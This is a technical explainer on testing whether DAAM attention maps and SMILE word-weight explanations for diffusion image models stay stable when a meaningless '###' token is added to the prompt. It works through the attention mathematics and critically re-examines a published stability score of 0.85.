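# Testing whether attention heatmaps for text-to-image models change when a meaningless symbol is added to the prompt

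## What the heatmaps show and what the test asks

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Related models edit a user's photograph according to an instruction such as "make this rainy". With either kind, the user can't directly tell which words produced which parts of the picture. Attention heatmaps are one way of trying to show this. Some mark the regions of the image that the model linked to a given word, and others shade the words of the prompt, with darker shading for words that mattered more.

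Attention heatmaps can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers test them. One easy test is to add a symbol that should mean nothing, such as "###", to the prompt and check whether the heatmap stays the same. Interpreting the result requires some knowledge of how a model turns a prompt into an image and what each kind of heatmap measures during that process.

### From prompt to image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models used in much of the heatmap research. First, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens. A single word may become one token or several, as *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025) notes. The software then adds a start token, an end token, and padding up to a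 fixed length of 77 tokens, as *STEDiff* (2026) illustrates with the prompt "a man riding a bicycle". If each word of "monkey with hat walking" maps to one token, that prompt occupies six positions with its start and end tokens, and padding fills the other 71.

A text encoder turns every token into a vector. In CLIP, the encoder that many Stable Diffusion versions use, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The vector for "hat" therefore carries some information about "monkey with", and the end token can draw on the whole prompt. According to *STEDiff*, a single end token already holds a substantial amount of the prompt's meaning. Padding tokens can carry meaning too. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads with copies of the end token, and that their vectors are nearly identical to the end token's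 own. Version 2.1 uses a different encoder, in which the padding and end token vectors form separate clusters.

To save computation, the model works on a latent, a compressed grid that stands in for the image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion uses a grid of 64 by 64, which starts as random numbers. A denoising network takes the noisy latent, the current step and the token vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. It was trained to do this by predicting the noise that developers had added to captioned images. The software removes part of the predicted noise and runs the network again, often a few dozen times. A decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), an interactive teaching tool for non-experts, explains that another setting, the guidance scale, controls how strongly the image adheres to the prompt.

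The seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, states that changing either the seed or the prompt alone gives a different image. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) kept the seed of a "lemon cake" image, changed the kind of cake in the prompt, and got pictures with a completely new structure. Fixing the seed therefore removes one source of variation from a comparison, but the image can still change when the prompt does.

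### How the words reach the image

At every denoising step, the token vectors influence the latent through cross-attention layers inside the network. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

$Q$ holds one query per row for each image location, which the layer computes from the features of the partly denoised image at that location. $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values, one row per token, which the layer computes from the token vectors with two separate learned matrices. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for each location and token, which is high when the query and key align. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores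 in its row, so each location's weights over the tokens are positive and sum to one. Multiplying by $V$ gives each location a weighted average of the token values, which the layer uses to update the image features there.

For example, at a location where the monkey's head is forming, the scaled scores might be 2 for "monkey", 0 for "with", 3 for "hat" and 0 for "walking", ignoring the special tokens. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.4, 1, 20.1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 29.5, gives weights of 0.25, 0.03, 0.68 and 0.03, which add up to one apart from rounding. This location therefore takes about two thirds of its text information from the value of "hat".

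The weights form a table with one row per image location and one column per token, so a single column can be laid back out on the image grid as a map. *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the result as one map per token, in the same arrangement as the image. Hertz and colleagues found that such maps match what the image shows, with the pixels of a bear giving more weight to the word "bear". The keys help determine where a token has influence and the values supply what it contributes, but a spatial heatmap shows only where the token has influence.

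The attention weights sum to one across all 77 positions, including the special tokens. In the maps in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, the end token and the padding next to it receive high attention, so the visible words share only the remainder. Imagen, the Google model that Hertz and colleagues studied, also has hybrid layers that combine text keys with image keys, so the text weights in those layers sum to less than one.

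### The spatial heatmap

A run produces many of these maps because each cross-attention layer contains several heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with their own learned matrices, and every head computes new weights at every step. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined the maps into one per word and called the results diffusion attentive attribution maps, or DAAM. Their opening example shows the image generated from the prompt "monkey with hat walking" beside separate maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking".

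DAAM records the attention weights as the image forms. The network first shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again, so the maps come in different sizes and the deepest layers give the coarsest ones. DAAM enlarges all of them to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, a standard way of scaling a picture up smoothly. It then adds them together:

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{i,j,\ell}\left(\tilde F^{(i)\downarrow}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]+\tilde F^{(i)\uparrow}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]\right).$$

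Here $D_k[x,y]$ is the heat that word $k$ receives at pixel $(x,y)$, and $\tilde F$ is an enlarged map. The sum runs over blocks $i$, denoising steps $t_j$ and heads $\ell$. The arrows mark the shrinking and enlarging halves of the network. Tang and colleagues also tried restricting the sum to the first or last few steps, or to some of the layers, and concluded that all the steps and layers contribute to the map's quality.

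An optional last step turns the graded map into a black-and-white one. A pixel counts as "on" if its heat reaches a chosen fraction of the highest heat in that word's map. Because the cut-off is relative, the black-and-white map for "hat" would stay the same if every value in the graded map fell by half. Published pictures can also hide differences in strength. Tang and colleagues rescale each map separately when they display maps side by side, and they warn that the map for a comma looks stronger than it is.

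Summing also removes any record of when attention changed during a run. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built a tool on DAAM that keeps the 30 steps of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 run separate, because they argue that a final map hides how attention reorganises along the way. Two runs could therefore end with similar DAAM maps even if their attention changed quite differently from step to step. Xiao and Legrady describe attention as an attribution signal, not a complete account of the mechanism, and they do not claim that their findings apply to newer architectures such as Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.

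### The word-weight heatmap

The second kind of heatmap assigns a number to each word of the prompt and shades the word accordingly. The most relevant example here comes from SMILE, a method that Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024) applied to image editing in *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE*. SMILE removes different combinations of words from the instruction, runs the editing model on each shortened version, measures how much each result differs from the original edit, and uses regression to estimate each word's contribution to the difference.

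Dehghani and colleagues call the resulting numbers "attention scores" and name one of their measures "Attention Area Under Curve". These names can be confusing, because SMILE never reads the model's attention weights. It only needs to send in text and receive images. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis that extends the work, Dehghani (2025) presents this as an advantage, since the method also runs on commercial systems whose internals are closed.

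For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", DAAM produces a heatmap for each word. The heatmap for "hat" might be brightest over the monkey's head. A word-weight method such as SMILE would give each word a number, perhaps 0.9 for "monkey", 0.05 for "with", 0.6 for "hat" and 0.3 for "walking" (invented values). The 0.6 measures how much the image changes when "hat" is removed, but not where it changes. DAAM's heatmap locates the attention to "hat" but doesn't show what the image would have looked like without the word. DAAM needs only one run, whereas SMILE needs a new image for every shortened prompt.

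Tang and colleagues decided against deleting or altering words because, in their pilot experiments, even minor changes to the input gave significantly different images. The method is better suited to an editing model, since the supplied photograph stays the same and probably determines much of the result. But the objection is still directly relevant to the "###" test, because adding a symbol is also a minor change to the input.

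Dehghani and colleagues tested editing models, including Instruct-Pix2Pix, so their test counts only if "text-conditioned generation" includes text-guided editing. Including it is reasonable because many editing methods use the same cross-attention as text-to-image models. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a large family of methods that edit images by manipulating it. The details can differ, though. Img2Img-Turbo, another model in the SMILE study, edits in a single diffusion step, so DAAM would have no series of steps to sum over.

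### The test

In its basic form the test takes four moves:

1. Run the model on a prompt, say "monkey with hat walking", and make the heatmap.
2. Add the inserted symbol: "monkey with hat walking ###".
3. Run the model again with everything else unchanged, including the seed and, for an editing model, the input photograph, and make the second heatmap.
4. Compare the two heatmaps on the words that both prompts share.

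Step 4 compares the result for "hat" from the first run with the result from the second. The result is a map in DAAM and a number in a word-weight heatmap. The inserted symbol also gets a map or number, but it has no counterpart in the first run.

"###" depicts nothing and modifies no other word, so a person asked which words produced the hat would give the same answer with or without it. If the heatmap differs between the two prompts, it seems to reflect something other than the meaning of the words. This reasoning assumes that the symbol is also meaningless to the model. The model receives "###" as one or more tokens with their own vectors, keys and values, just as it receives "hat", and whether it ignores them has to be tested. If the picture itself changes, a heatmap that changes with it may still be accurate.

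### Stability, consistency, faithfulness and fidelity

The test measures stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes in a way that should not matter. If "hat" scores 0.6 without the inserted symbol and 0.58 with it, the explanation is stable on that word. A fall to 0.2 would make it unstable. Dehghani and colleagues define stability more loosely, as small changes leaving the model's "predictions or explanations" largely unaffected. That definition does not separate the image from the heatmap, though either can change while the other stays the same.

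To test consistency, a tester runs "monkey with hat walking" three times, with no symbol added, and checks whether "hat" scores about 0.6 each time. The result depends on what the tester lets vary. With the seed and all other settings fixed, DAAM should return practically the same map on every run, so the tester learns little from perfect consistency. With a new seed each time, the monkey may appear elsewhere in the frame, and the heat would move with it. The term's meaning also varies in the literature. Dehghani's thesis first explains consistency as agreement across similar inputs, which is close to stability, and a few pages later as agreement across repeated runs of the same input.

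An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the output. Suppose the map for "hat" highlights the monkey's head, but the hat still appears when a researcher blocks the "hat" token inside the network. The map was unfaithful, even if it looked sensible. This could easily happen with CLIP, where later tokens, including the end token, also carry information about the hat. Agreement with human judgement does not show that an explanation is faithful. The accuracy measure of Dehghani and colleagues compares word weights with labels that mark which words ought to matter, but a model may have relied on other words.

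Fidelity applies only where a simple surrogate model stands in for the real one, as the regression does in SMILE. It measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the real model's outputs, usually through the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\left(f(X_i)-g(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i\left(f(X_i)-\bar f\right)^2},$$

where $f(X_i)$ is the image change that the real model produced for the $i$-th shortened prompt, $g(X_i)$ is the surrogate's prediction, and $\bar f$ is the average of the real changes. Say that four shortened prompts moved the image by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and that the surrogate predicted 0.25, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.005 and the squared deviations from the average to 0.2, so $R^2$ is 0.975, close to the maximum of one. DAAM has no surrogate and hence no fidelity score. And a surrogate can predict the size of every change well while its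 weights mislead about the cause, for instance when two words always disappear together and the regression cannot tell which of them did the work.

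## The published test that adds "###" to an editing instruction

Dehghani and colleagues published the "###" test in December 2024 as one of several checks on the word weights that SMILE produces for image-editing models. Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023) introduced SMILE in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE* as a general method for explaining machine-learning models using statistical distances. SMILE builds on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method that varies a model's input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

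Each of the three editing models in the test scored 0.85 out of a possible 1 for stability. It's hard to tell what this apparently good score measures without knowing how SMILE gets its weights and how the test compared them.

### How SMILE assigns the weights

SMILE compares the baseline edit, made with the full instruction, to edits of the same photograph made with shortened instructions. A six-word instruction such as "could you please make this rainy" has 64 combinations of kept and dropped words, counting the full instruction and the empty one. Dehghani and colleagues used 30 altered instructions, which they call perturbations, for each instruction in the "###" test. One passage in Dehghani's thesis describes removing or altering one word at a time, but removing single words gives only six versions of a six-word instruction, so the 30 presumably include versions with several words missing.

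The next step measures how far each new edit lies from the baseline. DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled images, converts every edited picture into a list of numbers, or features, that reflect its content more than its individual pixels. Dehghani and colleagues give the distance for version $j$ as

$$\Delta_j=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|a_k-b_{j,k}\right|^{p}\right)^{1/p},$$

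where $a_k$ is the $k$-th feature of the baseline edit, $b_{j,k}$ is the same feature of the new edit, and $p$ is a setting that controls how much large differences count. They call this a Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. To compute one for two lists of numbers, software normally sorts both lists first, and the printed formula has no sorting in it. With $p=1$, the lists (0, 1) and (1, 0) are 1 apart by the formula and 0 apart by the sorted version. The paper's pseudocode calls a Wasserstein function without spelling it out, so anyone who rebuilds the method has to choose.

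Before fitting anything, SMILE discards some of the shortened instructions. It pools the features of the baseline edit and the new edit, draws two random samples from the pool 100,000 times, and counts how often those samples lie further apart than the two real edits. If this happens often, SMILE treats the change as noise and leaves that version out. The filter is therefore most likely to remove edits that barely changed, even though they are evidence that the missing words hardly mattered. In the "###" test, the version that drops only the symbol would be among the most likely to be discarded if the symbol had no effect on the edit.

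The versions that remain go into a linear regression, which finds the word weights $\theta$ that best predict the distances:

$$\min_{\theta_0,\theta}\ \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j\left(\theta_0+\theta^{\top}z_j-\Delta_j\right)^2,\qquad w_j=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_j}{\sigma}\right)^2\right).$$

Here $J$ is the number of versions, $\theta_0$ is a constant, and $z_j$ is a row of ones and zeros that shows which words remain in version $j$. The factor $w_j$ gives more weight to versions closer to the full instruction. It depends on $\delta_j$, the Word Mover's Distance between version $j$ and the full instruction. This is the total distance the words of one text would have to move to match the words of the other, in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. The setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as this distance grows.

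Suppose, with invented distances, that the instruction is "make this rainy". Dropping "rainy" moves the edit by 0.7, dropping "make" moves it by 0.2, dropping both moves it by 0.9, and dropping "this" has no effect. The regression then gives $\Delta = 0.9 - 0.2\,(\text{make}) - 0\,(\text{this}) - 0.7\,(\text{rainy})$, where each word is 1 if the version kept it and 0 if not. The coefficients are negative because keeping an important word holds the edit near the baseline. The paper's heatmaps show positive weights, so the software presumably flips the sign or codes dropped words as 1 and kept words as 0.

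Real instructions won't fit the regression this neatly, because it assumes that the effects of words add up. If "heavy" changes the picture only when "rain" is also in the instruction, no single weight for "heavy" can represent that.

### The test and its result

For the stability test, Dehghani and colleagues edited one image with ten different instructions and extracted the weight of every word. They then added "###" to the end of each instruction, extracted the weights again, and compared the two sets of results with the Jaccard index. This is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of items that appear in either:

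$$\text{Jaccard}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The score ranges from 0 for two sets with nothing in common to 1 for two identical sets. The published figures are averages over the ten instructions, without individual scores or a measure of their spread.

The paper illustrates the test with the instruction "could you please make this rainy", whose six words get weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.01, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.90. When "###" is added at the end, the six words keep exactly the same weights and the symbol gets 0.10. These numbers are probably not measurements, because the same six values also appear in the paper's illustrations of accuracy and consistency, where they stand for other runs. The caption instead describes a comparison between "rainy weather" and "rainy", which would be a different test because "weather" has a meaning.

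The table sets the stability scores beside other figures that Dehghani and colleagues report for the same editing models.

| Editing model | Jaccard index with "###" | AUROC, ten instructions | Weighted $R^2$ | Standard deviation between repeat runs | Seconds for 60 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.127 | 1,208 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.008 | 1,222 |
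| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.078 | 277 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the accuracy measure based on the researchers' own keyword labels. It is the chance that a randomly chosen keyword gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen other word, so randomly ordered weights score about 0.5. Diffusers-Inpaint, a model for repainting parts of a picture, scored slightly below chance, with 0.44 when the instruction varied and 0.40 when the image varied.

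Diffusers-Inpaint's weighted $R^2$ of 0.13 supports the same conclusion. The regression used 64 perturbations of one instruction, "Transform the weather to make it snowing", and explained about an eighth of the variation in how far the edits moved. Adjusting for the number of words in the instruction lowers the figure to 0.016. Dehghani and colleagues attributed the low value to the model's poor performance and left the model out of their other fidelity experiments.

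A fit this poor suggests that the weights are mostly noise, which should change when SMILE runs again. A wrong explanation can still be stable if the same wrong words rank highest each time. But it would be surprising if weights from such a poor fit were exactly as stable as those for Instruct-Pix2Pix when the symbol is added, and the score shows no difference between the two.

### How the score could come out at 0.85 regardless

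The Jaccard index compares sets, but the regression produces a list of numbers, so someone has to decide which words or values go into each set. Dehghani and colleagues do not explain how they did this. The paper defines the index over two sets of "model predictions" and the thesis over two sets of "model attributions". In both, the results section describes extracting the coefficients and then computing the index, with no step in between.

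The choice matters even in the illustration, where none of the six weights changed:

- If each set holds the two words with the highest weights, both sets are "make" and "rainy", and the score is 1.
- If each set holds every word with a weight of at least 0.05, the first has five words and the second has the same five plus "###". The score is 5/6, or 0.83.
- If each set holds every word in the instruction, the score is 6/7, or 0.86.

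The last of these rules would make the test empty. An instruction with $n$ different words gives a first set of $n$ items. Adding the symbol gives a second set of $n+1$, the two share $n$, and so

$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The weights don't appear in this formula. The score would be the same even if "###" drastically changed the editing model's output or SMILE returned random numbers. A five-word instruction scores 0.83, a six-word instruction 0.86 and a seven-word instruction 0.88. Five instructions of five words and five of six words average 0.845, which rounds to 0.85.

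No published statement confirms that the sets were formed this way, so this is an inference. The main evidence is that three quite different models got the same score to two decimal places. They would have to match if the rule used only the words, because they all received the same instructions, but a match would be a surprising coincidence if the rule used the weights, given how much the models differ elsewhere in the table. The weights for Instruct-Pix2Pix vary about sixteen times as much between repeat runs as those for Img2Img-Turbo, yet this made no visible difference to the stability score.

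The instructions may be too long for this reading to be right. They would need to be about five or six words long to average 0.85. Some of the sample instructions in the thesis are that short, such as "Transform the weather to snowy", but others are far longer. A twenty-word description of a snow scene would score about 0.95, and a few of those among the ten would raise the average well above 0.85. Dehghani and colleagues don't list the ten instructions they used for the stability test.

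### The language-model scores and the code

A second set of results, from *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), fits the inference poorly. The paper extends the method to models that write text. The procedure is much the same, but it measures the distance between written answers instead of images. The paper's definition of stability again does not specify how to convert the coefficients into sets.

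The thesis reports the language-model version of the test, which uses ten prompts and "\*\*\*" instead of "###". OpenAI's GPT scored 0.62, LLaMA 0.45 and Claude 0.44. The formula $n/(n+1)$ can't produce the last two scores, because it gives 1/2 for a one-word prompt and more for longer prompts. The three scores also differ, whereas a rule based only on the words would give all three models the same score if they received the same prompts.

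So the language-model test must have used a different rule, probably one that depends on the weights. If the same rule produced the image scores, the $n/(n+1)$ explanation is wrong and something else explains the three identical values. Alternatively, the two experiments may have used different code. The thesis presents them as the same metric, which is evidence against different code, but the pattern of the image scores still looks much more like a word count than a comparison of weights, so this inference is plausible but unproven.

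The paper's code should show how the stability score was computed. The paper cites the Dependable Intelligent Systems Lab's *XWhy*, a general repository for SMILE, whose front page covers installation, an image example and the 2023 publication. The example on *XWhy*'s PyPI download page explains predictions made from a table of data. Neither example computes a stability score. The paper also cites a separate repository for explaining image editing, which is more likely to contain a scoring script.

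Anyone who has the ten instructions can do a quicker check by counting the different words in each one ($n$), calculating $n/(n+1)$, and averaging the results. If the average doesn't round to 0.85, the inference fails. If it does, a second check would be to shuffle the weights from the "###" runs among the words and compute the score again. If the score stays at 0.85 after shuffling, it does not depend on the weights.

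A new test can avoid the problem by leaving the inserted symbol out of the comparison. But if the sets contain every word, the score will then always be exactly 1, so the comparison has to use the weights themselves. A later section covers ways to do this.

### How much the weights vary without any symbol

Dehghani and colleagues also measured consistency by repeating the explanation of "Transform the weather to make it snowing" 1,000 times with 30 perturbations each. They report a standard deviation of 0.127 in the word weights for Instruct-Pix2Pix. For Diffusers-Inpaint, they report a variance of 0.0776 and a standard deviation of 0.0060. These two numbers appear to be swapped, because variance is the square of the standard deviation and 0.0776 squared is 0.0060. The table above therefore uses 0.078 as the standard deviation.

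A spread of 0.127 is large for the "###" test, which compares two explanations that both vary. If they vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.127$, or about 0.18. A word could easily go from 0.20 to 0.38 between two runs of the same instruction, even without the symbol. For Img2Img-Turbo the corresponding figure is only about 0.01, so the same change would be well outside the normal variation between runs. These are rough guides, since the paper gives one figure per model and does not explain how it combines the separate words.

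Some of this variation may come from which words SMILE drops. In one experiment, Dehghani and colleagues increased the number of perturbations to 256, and the adjusted $R^2$ values are consistent only with a seven-word instruction. Seven words allow only 128 combinations, so some must have been repeated, as would happen if SMILE chose them at random. Two explanations with 30 perturbations each could then rest on quite different shortened instructions. Using more perturbations didn't improve the fit either, as the weighted $R^2$ for Instruct-Pix2Pix fell from 0.78 with 32 perturbations to 0.51 with 256.

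The editing model may also add variation, but it's unclear whether the 1,000 repetitions captured it. At the running times in the table, Instruct-Pix2Pix would take about a week to produce 30 new edits 1,000 times. Dehghani and colleagues may have used faster hardware for this experiment, or they may have generated the images once and repeated only the later steps. If they reused the images, 0.127 would not include any variation from regenerating them.

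Related methods have a similar problem. *GLIME* (2023) compares two LIME explanations of the same classifier's output for the same image, differing only in random seed, and reports a Jaccard index below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples. Those explanations select image patches rather than words, so the number isn't directly comparable with 0.85, but it shows why a stability score needs a repeat-run score alongside it. Dehghani and colleagues report how much the weights vary between repeat runs, but not the Jaccard index, so there is no equivalent score without the symbol to compare with 0.85. A later section explains how to measure this noise floor.

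### What the test costs and what it gets right

With 60 perturbations, SMILE took 1,208 seconds on Instruct-Pix2Pix, or about 20 seconds per perturbation. LIME took 1,013 seconds on the same computer, so most of the time probably goes into producing the edited images, which both methods have to do. A "###" test needs two explanations per instruction. With 30 perturbations per explanation, it would take about 20 minutes per instruction, or a little under three and a half hours for ten instructions. Testing those ten on all three models would take about seven and a half hours.

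For short instructions, a tester could instead run every combination of words. A seven-word instruction needs 128 edits, which would take about 43 minutes on Instruct-Pix2Pix, and adding the symbol doubles that to 256 edits and 86 minutes. Running every combination removes the variation that comes from choosing which words to drop and ensures that the second explanation includes every shortened instruction from the first.

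The basic design has strengths. Like SMILE itself, it needs no access to the model's internals, and the change to the instruction is small and easy to reproduce. Dehghani and colleagues tried ten instructions on three models, and they published enough other measurements for a reader to notice that the stability scores look odd.

SMILE also estimates a weight for "###" itself by treating it as another word and dropping it from some versions of the instruction, but the published results leave this weight out. In the illustration it is 0.10, the same as for "could" and "you". A measured value would show how much the symbol affects the edited image, provided that the filter for small changes has not removed the versions that reveal this effect. If the weight were clearly different from zero, the symbol would not be meaningless to the editing model, and a change in the other words' weights would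 not be surprising.

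## Work out what an extra token must change in the attention computation

An inserted symbol can change the spatial heatmaps for the other words even if the model responds to it only weakly, because an extra token alters several parts of the calculation behind them. In a model with cross-attention, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, the changes happen in this order:

1. The text encoder produces different vectors for some of the other tokens.
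2. The symbol takes a position that padding would otherwise fill.
3. The softmax divides each location's attention among a different set of scores.
4. The layer's output changes, which alters the queries in later layers and then the latent.

In SMILE's word-weight heatmaps, the symbol adds a word to the regression. Apart from that, it can affect the weights only by changing the edited image.

### The text encoder

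CLIP's text encoder is causal, since its tokens can't draw on later ones. In each of the encoder's attention layers, token $i$ receives the update

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}T_{ij}W_v e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, $W_v$ is a learned matrix, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. In "monkey with hat walking ###", the symbol comes after every word, so it appears in none of their sums. The start token and the four words keep the same vectors as before. The end token and the padding come after the symbol, so their vectors change.

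If the symbol comes first, it enters the sum for every word. It also moves each word one position along, and CLIP adds a different learned vector at each position, so the words' vectors would change even if their attention weights on the symbol were zero.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use Google's T5 text encoder alongside CLIP. In T5, every token can attend to every other token, so adding a symbol anywhere in the prompt can change every token's vector.

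| Encoder and position of the symbol | Words before the symbol | Words after the symbol | End token and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, at the end | Same | None | Change |
| CLIP, in the middle | Same | Change | Change |
| CLIP, at the start | None | Change | Change |
| T5, anywhere | Change | Change | Change |

A tester can confirm this by encoding both prompts and subtracting the vectors. With CLIP and a symbol at the end, the differences for the words should be zero apart from rounding. If they aren't, the tokenizer has probably split the text differently, and the tester needs to fix the comparison before looking at heatmaps.

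A symbol at the start of the prompt may still have only a modest effect on the words. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, 2024) reports that, across 100 prompts, the start token in CLIP's encoder gets about 20 times as much attention as other tokens. In "### monkey with hat walking", the token "hat" can attend to the start token, the symbol, "monkey", "with" and itself. If the start token gets 20 times as much attention as each of the other four, the symbol gets 1/24 of the total, or about 4%. The effect can build up over the encoder's layers, and the shift in the words' positions adds to it.

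Kim and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for how similar the cross-attention maps of two tokens are:

$$\cos(A_i,A_j)\approx\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(k_i-k_j)^{\top}W^2(k_i-k_j)\right).$$

Here $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the two maps, $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the tokens' vectors, and $W^2$ combines the layer's learned weights with the spread of the queries. The cosine is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, even if one is brighter. The formula compares two tokens in one prompt, but it also gives a rough estimate of how much a word's map changes when its vector changes. If the expression after the $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ equals 0.1, the new map has a similarity of 0.95 to the old one, and if it equals 1, the similarity is 0.61. In the paper's measurements, the link between text vectors and maps was clear from the first denoising step and weakened later, presumably because the developing image has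 more influence on attention by then.

### The position taken from padding

The prompt length is fixed at 77 positions, so adding a one-token symbol to "monkey with hat walking" reduces the padding from 71 positions to 70. If a prompt already fills all 77 positions, the software cuts off whatever no longer fits, which could be a real word if the symbol is added at the start.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads prompts with copies of the end token, so adding a symbol at the end of the prompt changes only one of the encoder's 77 input tokens. Here, "###" replaces the end token in the sixth position. But the 71 positions after the symbol can all attend to it, so the encoder gives them all new vectors.

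New padding vectors matter only if the model uses its padding. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests this on six models, with 500 prompts and ten seeds per prompt. The researchers encoded each prompt as usual and also encoded a prompt made only of padding to get neutral vectors. They then generated images from two mixtures, one that kept the prompt's word vectors but used neutral padding, and another that kept the prompt's padding but replaced the word vectors with neutral ones. If the second mixture still produces the right picture, the padding must carry information about the prompt.

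They compared each set of images with the normal ones using kernel inception distance, which is near zero when two sets of images have similar features. For Stable Diffusion 2, the distance was 0.02 with only the real words and 31.09 with only the real padding, so the padding vectors made almost no difference. The result was the reverse for LLaMA-UNet, whose developers trained the text encoder for image generation, with a distance of 7.37 for the words and 0.48 for the padding. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose text encoders stayed frozen during training, behaved like Stable Diffusion 2 in this experiment.

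In LLaMA-UNet, the padding closest to the words carried the most information. The researchers generated images from one fifth of the padding at a time and scored how well they matched the prompt. The first fifth scored 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. A symbol added at the end of the prompt comes just before this padding, so a model of this kind could be quite sensitive to it.

The end token differs from ordinary padding because CLIP's training makes it a summary of the whole text. When the researchers kept only the end token's vector and made everything else neutral, images from Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.31 for their match to the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. For Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. Adding a symbol to the end of a CLIP prompt therefore changes the end token's vector, which can nearly replace the words' vectors, even though the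 words' vectors stay the same.

### The shared total in the softmax

Because each location's weights sum to one, a new token affects every other token's share. Take one location in one attention head, and let $s_w$ be the exponentiated score of word $w$ and $Z$ the sum of the exponentiated scores of all 77 tokens. The word's weight is $a_w=s_w/Z$. Now add the symbol while holding the location's query and the words' keys fixed. The word's score $s_w$ stays the same and only the sum changes, to $Z'$, so

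$$a'_w=\frac{s_w}{Z'}=a_w\cdot\frac{Z}{Z'}.$$

Every word's weight at that location is multiplied by the same number, $Z/Z'$. The new sum is $Z'=Z+u+(p'-p)$, where $u$ is the symbol's exponentiated score, and $p$ and $p'$ are the totals for the end token and padding before and after the insertion.

Suppose the prompt is "red car" and two image locations, A and B, start with identical scores. The symbol's key matches the query at B better than the query at A. In this invented example, the exponentiated scores are:

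| Token | Before, at A and B | After, at A | After, at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| "red" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "car" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| End and padding | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| "###" | none | 5 | 25 |
| Sum | 100 | 104 | 124 |
| Weight of "red" | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Weight of "car" | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.161 |

"Car" still has twice the weight of "red" at both locations. But the map for "car" was equally bright at A and B before the extra token was added, and now B is about 16% dimmer than A. The token has changed the map's shape without changing anything about the car or its relation to "red". If A is the brightest spot and the tester converts the map to black and white with a cut-off at 90% of the highest heat, B switches from on to off.

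The multiplier can also be computed from the recorded weights, without the raw scores. Let $c$ be the combined weight of the end token and padding before the insertion, and $c'$ the combined weight of the end token, padding and symbol afterwards. The start token and the words make up the rest, and their scores have not changed, so

$$\frac{Z}{Z'}=\frac{1-c'}{1-c}.$$

At location B, $c$ is 0.10 and $c'$ is 34/124, or 0.274. The multiplier is 0.726/0.90, or 0.806, and multiplying 0.200 by it gives 0.161 again.

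### Why the start token limits the direct effect

In practice, the start token's share is often larger than the 60% in the example. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, averaged the cross-attention weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over 2,600 prompts and found that the start token's weight was above 0.9. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) reports a weight above 0.8 at every denoising step, except for prompts the model had memorised from its training data, where the start token gets very little.

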